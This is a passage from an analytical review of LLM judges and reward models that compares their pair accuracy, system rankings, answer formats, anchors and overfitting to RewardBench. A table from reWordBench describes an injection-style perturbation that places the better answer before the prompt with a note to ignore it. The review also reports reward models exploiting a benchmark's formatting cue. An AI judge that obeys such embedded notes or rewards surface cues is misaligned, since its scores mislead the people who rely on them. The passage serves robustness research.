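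Of Gera and colleagues' 48 judges, 42 had an α above 1. α varied widely with the form of the verdict, averaging 3.6 across the ten LLMs for labels, 2.5 for numbers, 2.1 for comparisons with the anchor and 1.5 for the probability of "yes". This may be partly because the win rates leave out ties. With only five labels, two answers of similar quality often get the same label, so the pairs that are counted are mostly those with a clear difference.

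Gera and colleagues offer two explanations for decisiveness. One is that voters have different tastes, which brings human win rates closer to 50%. The other is that judges may rely on cues that identify strong systems. The researchers take the differences between judges as evidence for the second explanation, because every judge was compared with the same human votes, but they can't settle the question. The judges might also differ because some make more random errors than others.

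More decisive judges tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and tau. Exaggeration alone can't correct a wrong order, because the curve never moves a win rate across 50%, but it can reduce the number of prompts needed. When people prefer a system on 55% of prompts, a judge with α = 3 needs about 75 prompts for a 95% chance of the right order, compared with 270 for a judge that reproduces the human win rate.

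The correlation may also have a simpler cause: random errors lower both α and tau. If so, making a judge more emphatic would not improve its rankings. The link is also loose. GPT-4o had the highest α, 5.49, when it used labels, but its tau was 0.77. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the best reward model, had a higher tau, 0.82, with an α of only 1.84.

Decisiveness explains another of Gera and colleagues' results. For each judge, they calculated how often it agreed with the voters on the winner of a pair of systems, and the average squared error in its win rates. Agreement on winners correlated with tau at 0.96 with Bradley-Terry aggregation, but the squared error correlated with tau at only −0.19.

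The high figure is almost guaranteed, since tau also counts pairs of systems in the right order. The low figure is more informative. Small errors in win rates near 50% change rankings, whereas much larger errors further from 50% usually don't. For example, a judge that turns a human win rate of 80% into 94% has a squared error of 0.0196 but still picks the right winner. If it turns 52% into 48%, the squared error is only 0.0016, but it picks the wrong winner.

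A judge that ranks systems well may still be a poor guide to how much better one system is than another. For example, it could report a 94% win rate for a system that people would prefer only 80% of the time.

### Judges that follow the stronger system

A judge can also exaggerate gaps by favouring the generally stronger system even when that system's answer is wrong. This can be detected on maths problems, because each solution is either right or wrong. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight LLMs solve problems from three datasets and then judge pairs of the solutions. For each pair, the judge had to decide whether both solutions were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was.

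When exactly one solution was correct, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which system wrote the correct one. The table shows five examples with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, including the highest and lowest accuracies that Stephan and colleagues list. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the two systems' overall scores on the dataset. It is positive when the correct solution came from the stronger system.

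| Correct solution by | Wrong solution by | Gap | Judge's accuracy | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | +57 | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | +8 | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | −7 | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | −40 | 14.5% | 62 |

For the four largest judges, the gap accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy between such samples. Accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker system had the correct solution. These samples are small because a weak system is rarely right where a strong one is wrong.

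A hypothetical example shows the effect on a ranking. Suppose only the stronger system is right on 30 prompts and only the weaker one is right on another 10. The judge must choose one answer for each prompt. It picks the correct answer on 95% of the first 30 and 20% of the other 10.

| | Prompts | Judge picks the stronger system | Judge picks the weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger system is right | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
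| Only the weaker system is right | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 36.5 | 3.5 |

The judge is right on 30.5 of the 40 prompts, a pair accuracy of 76%. It ranks the systems correctly but gives the stronger one a win rate of 0.91 instead of 0.75. By the earlier formula for the judge's win rate, nearly all its errors favour the stronger system. A judge with the same accuracy but purely random errors would give a win rate of 0.63, so pair accuracy alone does not show whether a judge overstates or understates the gap.

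Real judges did well at the corresponding task in Stephan and colleagues' study. The large judges consistently picked more answers from the better of two systems, and those with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of system pairs. The same judges were of little use for choosing individual answers. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between the two systems' solutions to each problem, its selections were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the better system's solutions. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the gain was 0.9 points. On average, no judge's selections were more accurate than a majority vote among the two solutions and a third written by the judge.

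It is less clear why the judges follow the stronger system. Stephan and colleagues suspect that strong systems write more convincingly. They trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns, and the classifiers were right 70 to 75% of the time. But always guessing "both correct" would already be right about half the time, because the judges gave that verdict that often.

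The problems themselves may also be part of the explanation. If a strong system fails on a problem, the problem is probably hard for the judge too, and the judge may make the same mistake. In the last row of the table of real cases, Llama 3.1 70B judged its own wrong solutions. A weak system can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, particularly on the multiple-choice dataset, and a judge that reads the reasoning has some grounds for rejecting the solution. The judge could also say that both solutions were correct or that neither was, so an accuracy of 14.5% doesn't mean it preferred the wrong solution in all the other cases.

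The cause matters because a judge that relies on style can rank the weaker system higher. In the example with 40 prompts, suppose the weaker system has the more convincing style and the judge favours it as strongly as it favoured the stronger system before. The judge is then right on 20% of the 30 prompts where the stronger system's response is better, and on 95% of the 10 where it is worse. Its pair accuracy falls to 39%, and the stronger system's win rate drops from 0.91 to 0.16.

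## Prompt wording, answer format and aggregation as confounds

An LLM judge's performance depends partly on the wording of the prompt and the answer format. One benchmark may require a choice between two answers, and another a score out of 100. A judge that handles one format better than the other can rank differently on the two benchmarks, even if judging pairs of answers and ranking systems require the same ability. This difference in format could explain some of the reported gap between the two tasks.

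### One model, four formats

The four realisations in JuStRank measure the effect, because the same ten LLMs judged the same answers in each. The table shows each realisation's tau with the human ranking, averaged over the ten LLMs and the aggregation rules.

| Form of the verdict | How it becomes a score | Mean tau | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Rating from 0 to 100, used as it stands | 0.75 | 0.06 |
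| Label | Five labels, converted to 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Comparison with anchor | Five verdicts, from much worse than the anchor's answer to much better, converted to −2 to 2 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "yes" | P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Numbers and labels did significantly better than the other two. This was unexpected, because many researchers recommend asking LLMs for comparisons instead of absolute scores. Still, the averages are close. The best and the worst differ by about 60 of the 1,711 pairs of systems.

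Individual models varied much more. To separate the influences, Gera and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in tau goes with each factor. They report the results as

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

This came to 0.81 for the choice of model, 0.51 for the realisation, 0.78 for the interaction between the two, and 0.02 for the aggregation rule. The values add up to more than 1 because each has its own denominator. The model's effect is 4.3 times the unexplained variation, the interaction's is 3.5 times, and the realisation's is 1.0 times.

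An interaction means that the best format depends on the model. These are the taus of five of the LLMs with Bradley-Terry aggregation:

| Judge | Number | Label | Comparison with anchor | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
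| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o ranks first of the ten LLMs at comparing answers with the anchor, but seventh at scoring them numerically. GPT-4o mini beats it by 0.03 with numerical scores and loses by 0.15 in comparisons. Whether GPT-4o is a better judge than GPT-4o mini therefore depends on the answer format, and the same is true of most claims about the best judge. Qwen2.5-72B is an exception, since it comes first or second in every format.

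The interaction figure probably overstates the point a little, because forty combinations of model and format have more ways to differ than four formats do, and Mistral Large's 0.37 is an extreme case. But the reordering is also visible without that case. The published scores give a Spearman's rho of 0.88 between the ten LLMs' order with numbers and their order with labels, 0.54 between their order with numbers and their order in comparisons, and only 0.28 between their order with numbers and their order by the probability of "yes". The answers, the human ranking and the aggregation rule were the same for all four formats.

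Gera and colleagues tested each answer format with only one wording, so the effects of format and wording are hard to separate. They acknowledge that LLM judges are sensitive to phrasing and that this may have affected their results. Rewording the request for a number from 0 to 100 might have changed the scores as much as switching to labels did.

### Two options or five

Gao and colleagues also varied the answer format. In a binary comparison, the judge had to name the better answer. In a five-level comparison, it either named the better answer and called the difference slight or significant, or declared a tie. They converted the five levels into wins by counting a significant difference as six wins for the better system, a slight one as two, and a tie as one win for each system.

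Binary comparison gave a better ranking than comparison with more answer levels in 20 of 24 cases (12 judges on two sets of prompts, with Bradley-Terry aggregation). On the Arena Hard prompts, the extra levels generally hurt the weaker judges most. Rho fell from 0.67 to 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.81 to 0.65 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 0.84 to 0.92.

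Gao and colleagues note that the decline was especially large for open-source models, and suggest that these may be worse at following complex instructions. Difficulty with the instructions would have lowered measured performance, because any reply without a usable verdict was replaced with a random one. If that happened often, part of the decline reflects failure to follow the answer format rather than inability to tell good answers from bad. The weighting of six wins to two may also have contributed, since it gives a careless "significantly better" three times the influence of a slight preference.

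Binary comparison also did well against scoring one answer at a time. On Arena Hard, with Bradley-Terry aggregation for both, it made almost no difference for GPT-4o (a rho of 0.94 either way), but raised Llama-3.1-70B from 0.72 to 0.93 and the small Mixtral 8x7B from 0.27 to 0.74. However, it requires far more calls to the judge. Scoring 18 systems on 500 prompts takes 9,000 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 153,000. When Gao and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of calls, scoring did slightly better for strong judges, and comparison kept its advantage for some of the weaker ones. They also found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, it is better to use more prompts than to make more comparisons per prompt.

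The format changed the order of the judges here as well. On the Alpaca Eval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B came eighth of 12 with binary comparisons, but second when the judges scored single answers and the scores were averaged. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from second to sixth.

### When scores bunch together

The aggregation rule made little difference on average in JuStRank, but it matters a great deal for some judges. When Llama-3.1-70B scored Alpaca Eval answers one at a time, the mean of its scores gave a rho of 0.56 with the human ranking, the median gave 0.18, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the same scores gave 0.88.

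Gao and colleagues trace this to scores that are nearly all alike. Their judges scored answers from 0 to 9, and they averaged the possible scores by the probability the judge gave to each, so a judge that put 70% on 7 and 30% on 8 would give 7.3. Small differences therefore survive. An invented example with five prompts shows how the two rules treat them:

| | Prompts 1 to 4, each | Prompt 5 | Mean | Prompts won |
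|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 7.1 | 4.0 | 6.48 | 4 |
| System Y | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.80 | 1 |

The mean ranks Y first because of one large difference. A win rate or a Bradley-Terry fit ranks X first because both methods count a lead of 0.1 as a full win. Which ranking is right depends on whether the small differences reflect quality or noise.

Llama-3.1-70B's small score differences on Alpaca Eval evidently carried information, but Mistral Large's did not when it judged by the probability of "yes" in JuStRank. These probabilities lie very close to 0 or 1, so the gaps between most answers are tiny. Mistral Large's tau was 0.73 with mean aggregation but 0.37 with Bradley-Terry.

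No aggregation rule is safest overall. In Gao and colleagues' results for single-answer scores, Bradley-Terry beats the mean for nine of the 12 judges on Alpaca Eval but loses to it for nine of the 12 on Arena Hard. With binary comparisons, Bradley-Terry and a plain win rate produce the same ranking because every system is compared with the same opponents equally often.

### Why the two studies disagree about comparisons

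Gera and colleagues found comparisons worse than direct scores, but Gao and colleagues found binary comparisons as good or better. Much of the disagreement may come from what each study means by a comparison. Comparing every pair of the 63 systems was not feasible, so the JuStRank judges compared each answer only with the anchor's, on a five-level scale. Gao and colleagues also tested nearly the same format, with the same anchor and the Arena Hard prompts. The table gives their taus, all with Bradley-Terry aggregation, for six LLMs that appear in both studies.

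| Judge | Binary, all opponents | Binary, anchor only | Five levels, anchor only | Single-answer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

With the anchor held fixed, giving judges five options instead of two lowers tau for four of the six judges, so JuStRank probably tested one of the weaker forms of comparison. Its published prompt also always puts the system's answer first, whereas Gao and colleagues used both orders.

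The results for Llama-3.1-70B still conflict. Single-answer scoring is its worst format in the table, but giving a number was its best in JuStRank, with a tau of 0.80. The two studies used different scales and instructions and extracted the scores differently, so "scoring one answer" is not a single format either.

In JuStRank's plot against RewardBench, the LLM judges used this five-level comparison. Eight of the ten LLMs rank systems worse this way than with numeric scores, and their average tau with Bradley-Terry aggregation is 0.70 instead of 0.77. Reward models have no prompt format that could lower their scores, so the plot probably understates how well LLM judges perform relative to them. GPT-4o mini, for example, has a tau of 0.66 in this format, close to the weakest reward model's 0.63, but 0.80 with numeric scores, close to the best reward model's 0.82.

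### The choice of anchor

Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval compare every system with one anchor, which requires far fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but the ranking may depend on which system is the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this by having five judges compare all pairs of 22 systems on 750 prompts, about 866,000 comparisons in total. They could then work out the ranking each anchor would have produced.

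With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, comparing every system with a single anchor produced rankings whose tau with the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the anchor. The best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a system of middling strength. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest system in the set, and the weakest systems also made poor anchors.

An extreme anchor gives nearly every system the same verdict. With o3 as the anchor, the judge DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3 to all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if the two systems get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best choice.

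Uninformative prompts increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. An 80% chance of detecting that one system wins 55% of informative prompts requires 617 informative prompts. The benchmark has 750 prompts in total, but it would need about 1,010 with o3 Mini as the anchor (617 / 0.61, the share of prompts that are informative) and about 1,370 with o3.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18. But they compared 22 anchors and only five judges, and a larger group usually has a wider range. The standard deviations are closer, at 0.04 to 0.07 for anchors and about 0.07 for judges.

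Using an anchor instead of comparing all pairs seems to make little difference to agreement with the human ranking. DeepSeek-V3 had a tau of 0.48 with the average anchor and 0.50 when it compared all pairs. For the other four judges, the difference was at most about 0.01 in either direction. Agreement falls when the anchor is an extreme system, which many benchmark designers choose. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the worst anchors.

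Gao and colleagues also found that stronger anchors tended to give worse rankings with most of the strong judges. But the best anchor depends on which systems are being compared. To compare leading systems with one another, the anchor has to be about as strong as they are.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Using an anchor assumes that if a judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it would also prefer A to B. But judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) counted such cycles on the AlpacaEval prompts, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

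GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of prompts when the three systems were far apart in strength, and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's formed one on 21 to 23% of prompts, regardless of the systems. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Position bias doesn't explain all the cycles, because GPT-4 Turbo produced some on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference.

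Across 20 systems, Xu and colleagues found no cycles where GPT-4 Turbo preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on average. A few appeared when they showed each pair in only one, randomly chosen order. The sizes of the average preferences were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus on 68% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus on 68% of prompts, but it won on 72%.

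Small inconsistencies can still swap systems with adjacent ranks. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems in turn as the anchor, only 20% of systems kept the same rank throughout, and two rankings agreed on the exact rank of 61% of systems on average. They attribute this to inconsistent preferences. Uninformative prompts and ordinary sampling error would have the same effect on systems of similar strength, and the count of unchanged ranks doesn't distinguish between these causes.

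Comparing all pairs of systems and fitting a Bradley-Terry model, instead of comparing each system with a single anchor, raised the ranking's tau with Chatbot Arena's from 0.82 to 0.86. That puts four more of the 190 pairs of systems in the same order as Chatbot Arena. A statistical correction for answer length had a much larger effect, raising the single-anchor ranking's tau from 0.63 to 0.82.

Better instructions did little to remove the cycles. A checklist of criteria reduced them slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both order sensitivity and cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, also describes the gains from prompt changes as limited, and counts six templates in all. The result for ties is consistent with Gao and colleagues' study, in which binary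 comparison did better than five-level comparison, although the two studies measured different things.

### How much of the gap the format explains

Changing only the answer format can reorder LLM judges about as much as changing the task might. In JuStRank, the order of ten LLM judges when they gave numeric scores had a rho of only 0.54 with their order when they made comparisons, even though both formats were tested on ranking. If a pair benchmark and a ranking benchmark ordered LLM judges this differently and also used different prompts, the prompts could explain the difference even if the tasks required the same abilities. This applies to the LLM judges in the RewardBench plot, so their part of the plot is weak evidence for a gap.

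The reward models in the plot, however, get no instructions about how to judge, so prompt wording and answer format cannot explain any change in their order. Any such change must come from the data, the aggregation, the task itself, or how developers trained the models.

The strongest evidence that format does not fully explain the gap comes from the AlpacaFarm comparison. Gao and colleagues scored the same binary choices both as pair judgments and as a ranking, and the order of the 12 judges still differed substantially between the two scores. Han and Kim also computed both scores from one set of verdicts, but the order of their five judges stayed the same apart from ties. The evidence for a gap is therefore mixed when the format is fixed.

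Both of those studies used a single format, and the size of the gap may depend on the format. Labels are probably an example, because they produce many ties, which should lower pair accuracy by leaving the judge unable to choose between two answers. Ties matter much less over 500 prompts, and labels were one of the two best formats for ranking systems in JuStRank. A judge could therefore look mediocre on pairs and excellent on systems purely because of the scale it uses.

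A clean test would have every system answer every prompt and have people vote on the same pairs of answers that the judges see. It would compute pair accuracy and the system ranking from the same verdicts, treating ties, answer order and unusable replies the same way for both. It would repeat this with several answer formats and several wordings of each, and include reward models as judges, since they have no prompt wording to vary. It would then order the judges by pair accuracy and by how well they rank systems, and correlate the two orders. A difference between the orders could be attributed to the task only if this correlation were clearly lower than the correlations between two wordings of the same task and between two halves of the prompts.

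## Overfitting to pairwise benchmarks as a confound

Overfitting might explain why a reward model does better on RewardBench than at ranking systems, because developers of reward models want a high RewardBench score. Gera and colleagues raise this possibility. Prompt wording and answer format can't explain the difference.

The word "overfitting" can refer to three different problems. Test prompts may leak into the training data. Developers may try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. The benchmark's pairs may also differ from the answers that competing systems write, so that a model gets better at judging the pairs without getting better at ranking the systems. Only the first two are overfitting in the strict sense. In the third case, the model's improvement is real but of little use for a leaderboard.

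### Where RewardBench's pairs come from

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. They took most of the material from existing datasets.

| Section | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
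| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually a polished answer that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request (490 pairs), or a helpful reply to a harmless request with alarming words (250) | The opposite behaviour |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human maths solution, or correct code | Faulty maths solution by an LLM, or code with a bug |

This method gives reliable labels, but few of the pairs resemble leaderboard comparisons. Only 495 of the 2,985, about one in six, compare two ordinary chat answers. These are the whole Chat section and 137 pairs from Chat Hard, and they make up about a third of the overall score because the four sections count equally. Many of these pairs are also very easy. In one subset, the answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In another, one answer was rated 10 and the other 1.

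### Test prompts in the training data

The best-documented case of leakage concerns the Skywork reward models, one of which is among JuStRank's judges. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained these models on about 82,000 pairs from public sources. The RewardBench team then warned that some 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated the dataset containing these prompts, and the team suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

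Liu and colleagues used the team's script to look for long runs of matching words in their own data and in two other popular datasets.

| Training data | Overlapping training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Overlap is evidently common, and many open reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard were trained on these collections. But the overlap doesn't seem to have helped the Skywork models. When Liu and colleagues retrained them on the cleaned data, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no difference.

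Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, so the cleaner data may not account for the whole gain. Leakage gave no advantage, which makes sense because only the prompts overlapped. The training pairs contained other answers, and training on a prompt doesn't by itself teach a model which of two new answers is better. Leaked answers and labels would be much more serious, but the script compared only prompts.

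### Choosing models by their score

Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, which ranged from 87.6 to 93.8. The top three scored 93.8, 93.7 and 93.6. On a benchmark of this size and design, a score near 94 has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone, so the order of those three means very little.

If eight models were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the top score would be about 0.7 points too high on average, or about 1.3 points with 100 models. The real inflation is smaller because all the models are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are partly correlated. This selection effect can decide which model ranks first on a crowded leaderboard, but it can't produce a five-point lead.

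The choice of training data matters far more. The table shows RewardBench scores for Llama 3.1 8B trained on Preference 700K and on the original Skywork data.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
| Skywork | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |

The average rose by 5.6 points, almost entirely because of Chat Hard, while the score on ordinary chat fell by 2.2. The larger Gemma 2 27B showed the same pattern, gaining 19.7 points on Chat Hard and losing 1.7 on Chat. The Skywork data include well-written answers with deliberate errors, pairs of refusals and harmful replies, and a lot of maths and code, so they overlap heavily with three of RewardBench's four sections. Liu and colleagues say they chose maths and code because developers want to improve these abilities. A model that learns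 to spot well-disguised errors has also improved, but the higher average is not evidence that it compares ordinary answers any better.

Such choices also pass from one model to the next. ArmoRM, the top model in Lambert and colleagues' original results, picked the better answer in 73% of the Skywork training pairs. Liu and colleagues later filtered their data further and reached 96.8 with a model they did not release. They say they can't tell whether such high scores come from overfitting or from a better reward model.

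### New prompts and lower scores

A fresh set of questions is the usual test for overfitting. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Of the eight earlier tests in their comparison, only one used unseen prompts. The new benchmark has six sections:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some of the wrong answers come from models that Malik and colleagues told to make subtle errors. Two LLMs checked each answer, and it stayed in only if they agreed.
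- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt has an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u, and a program checks whether the answer obeys it.
- **Maths (183).** The most common answer among several models served as a provisional key, which people then checked.
- **Safety (450).** The judge must recognise when a model should comply and when it should refuse.
- **Focus (495).** The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt.
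- **Ties (102).** Several answers are correct, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, without large gaps among the correct ones.

Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 92.5 on the old benchmark to 73.1 on the new one. Part of this drop comes from the format, because finding one correct answer among four is harder than choosing between two. If a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a model that picks the right answer from two 92.5% of the time will pick it from four about 83% of the time. On this rough assumption, the format accounts for about half of the 19-point drop. The rest could come from harder questions or from the loss of familiar ones, but Malik and colleagues changed both at once, so we can't tell from the drop how much each contributed.

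Malik and colleagues offer a more direct sign of overfitting. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which they say may indicate "metric capture" of the first version. The difference could also arise because their own models shared a training set-up, and because leading models from elsewhere had scores bunched near the top of the old benchmark, which weakens any correlation.

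General LLMs also did relatively better on the new benchmark. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B beat GPT-4o by seven points on the original RewardBench, but on RewardBench 2 it scored 75.8, behind Claude Opus 4 at 76.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Overfitting would produce a shift in this direction, but so would the use of newer and stronger LLMs than GPT-4o in the second comparison.

By late 2024, the best Skywork model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, leaving little room for improvement. On RewardBench 2, the best model in Malik et al. (2025) scored 84.1. It was already close to the ceiling on Focus (98.4) and Safety (96.7), and had the most room to improve on precise instruction following (66.3).

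### The same pairs in different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. It tested seven reward models and three LLMs trained specifically as judges, all of which were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four of the reward models judged correctly before and after some of the changes. The starting values differ because not every change applies to every pair.

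| Change | Skywork 8B | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | GRM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 91 → 89 | 85 → 85 | 88 → 86 | 90 → 88 |
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 90 → 76 |
| Put the better answer before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 92 → 64 |
| Swap the format of the final answers in maths | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 93 → 80 |

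Paraphrasing lowers accuracy a lot, but the drop probably overstates the models' weakness. An LLM wrote the paraphrases, and it may have removed the small flaw that made one answer worse or added a new flaw. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee equal meaning. They also didn't test a general chat model. If an LLM that nobody had tuned to RewardBench lost as much accuracy, the cause would be ordinary brittleness rather than overfitting.

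The maths result is better evidence of overfitting because it involves a quirk of the benchmark. In every RewardBench maths pair, the correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one gives it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork 8B lost 22 points, while InternLM2, an older model, lost none. Skywork may have learned this preference from training data in which good solutions often use boxes, without anyone targeting the benchmark, but the preference raises its RewardBench score either way. Maths makes up an eighth of the overall score, so a 22-point change there moves the total by less than three points. Removing the cue would lower the score less than swapping the formats, which makes the cue misleading.

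Wu and colleagues also report that the reward model with the highest accuracy before a change lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. That count overstates the effect, because four of the seven models started within about a point of one another. Differences in set-up can matter as much as rewording. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B judged only 79% of the unaltered pairs correctly in Wu and colleagues' test, although Liu and colleagues report at least 89.9% for it in every section.

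Choosing a reward model by its score on the original RewardBench can still mean rejecting a more robust one. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another to give similar scores to paraphrases of an answer. The second was less accurate than the first on the original Chat pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the altered pairs (82.6% against 78.3%).

### Pairs that no leaderboard would contain

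LLMBar, the dataset behind most of Chat Hard, lets researchers compare natural pairs with artificial ones. It has 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones. In 226 of the adversarial pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different prompt. In another 47, the worse answer is an unhelpful one from GPT-4. People wrote or selected the other 46 pairs.

Gao and colleagues found that the ranking of judges on the natural pairs is closer to their system-level ranking than the ranking on the adversarial pairs is. The difference in sample size strengthens this finding. With only 100 natural pairs, a judge's accuracy has a standard error of about four points, compared with less than three for the adversarial pairs, so chance should have distorted the ranking on the natural pairs more. Competing systems seldom answer the wrong question, so a judge's ability to notice when they do will rarely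 affect a leaderboard.

The same mismatch may explain much of reward models' lead over general LLMs on RewardBench. The cleaned Skywork 8B model scores 6.4 points higher than GPT-4o overall. It is 12.3 points ahead on Chat Hard, 10.1 on Reasoning and 4.6 on Safety, but 1.4 behind on Chat. Its whole advantage comes from sections made up mostly of bugs, refusals and off-target answers. RewardBench 2 doesn't remove this problem, since its Focus section uses the same technique as LLMBar's adversarial half.

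### Checking the prediction against JuStRank

If developers have overfitted their newer reward models to RewardBench, those models should compare less well with general LLMs at ranking systems than they do on RewardBench. The table lists judges with scores on both tasks. The RewardBench figures are averages over the four sections, and the tau values use Bradley-Terry aggregation. RewardBench tested an earlier release of GPT-4o than JuStRank did.

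| Judge | Type | RewardBench | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, cleaned | Reward model | 93.1 | 0.778 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 90.8 | 0.763 |
| InternLM2-20B | Reward model | 90.2 | 0.717 |
| OffsetBias-8B | Reward model | 89.4 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | General LLM | 86.7 | 0.774 with numbers, 0.809 with comparisons |
| Eurus-RM-7b | Reward model | 82.8 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3 70B | General LLM | 76.1 | 0.749 with numbers, 0.633 with comparisons |

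Half of the prediction holds. Four reward models beat GPT-4o on RewardBench by three to six points, yet none clearly beats it at ranking systems. Eurus leads Llama 3 70B by almost seven points on RewardBench but ranks systems no better, and it does much worse than Llama when Llama gives numeric scores.

The other half fails because the newer reward models are not the ones that lose most. Eurus, among the oldest in the table, has the lowest tau, while Skywork, the newest, is the best of the five reward models on both tasks. The five models' order on RewardBench correlates with their order on the ranking task (rho = 0.7), so the benchmark was a fairly good guide within this small group.

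JuStRank's other reward models support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues list the developers of URM and GRM among those who adopted the Skywork data, so these two models and Skywork are the most likely to have inherited any overfitting. These three have an average tau of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the five older reward models and 0.77 for the ten general LLMs when they gave numeric scores. URM has the highest tau of any reward model, although Wu and colleagues found that adding a misplaced answer and a note to ignore it could halve its accuracy.

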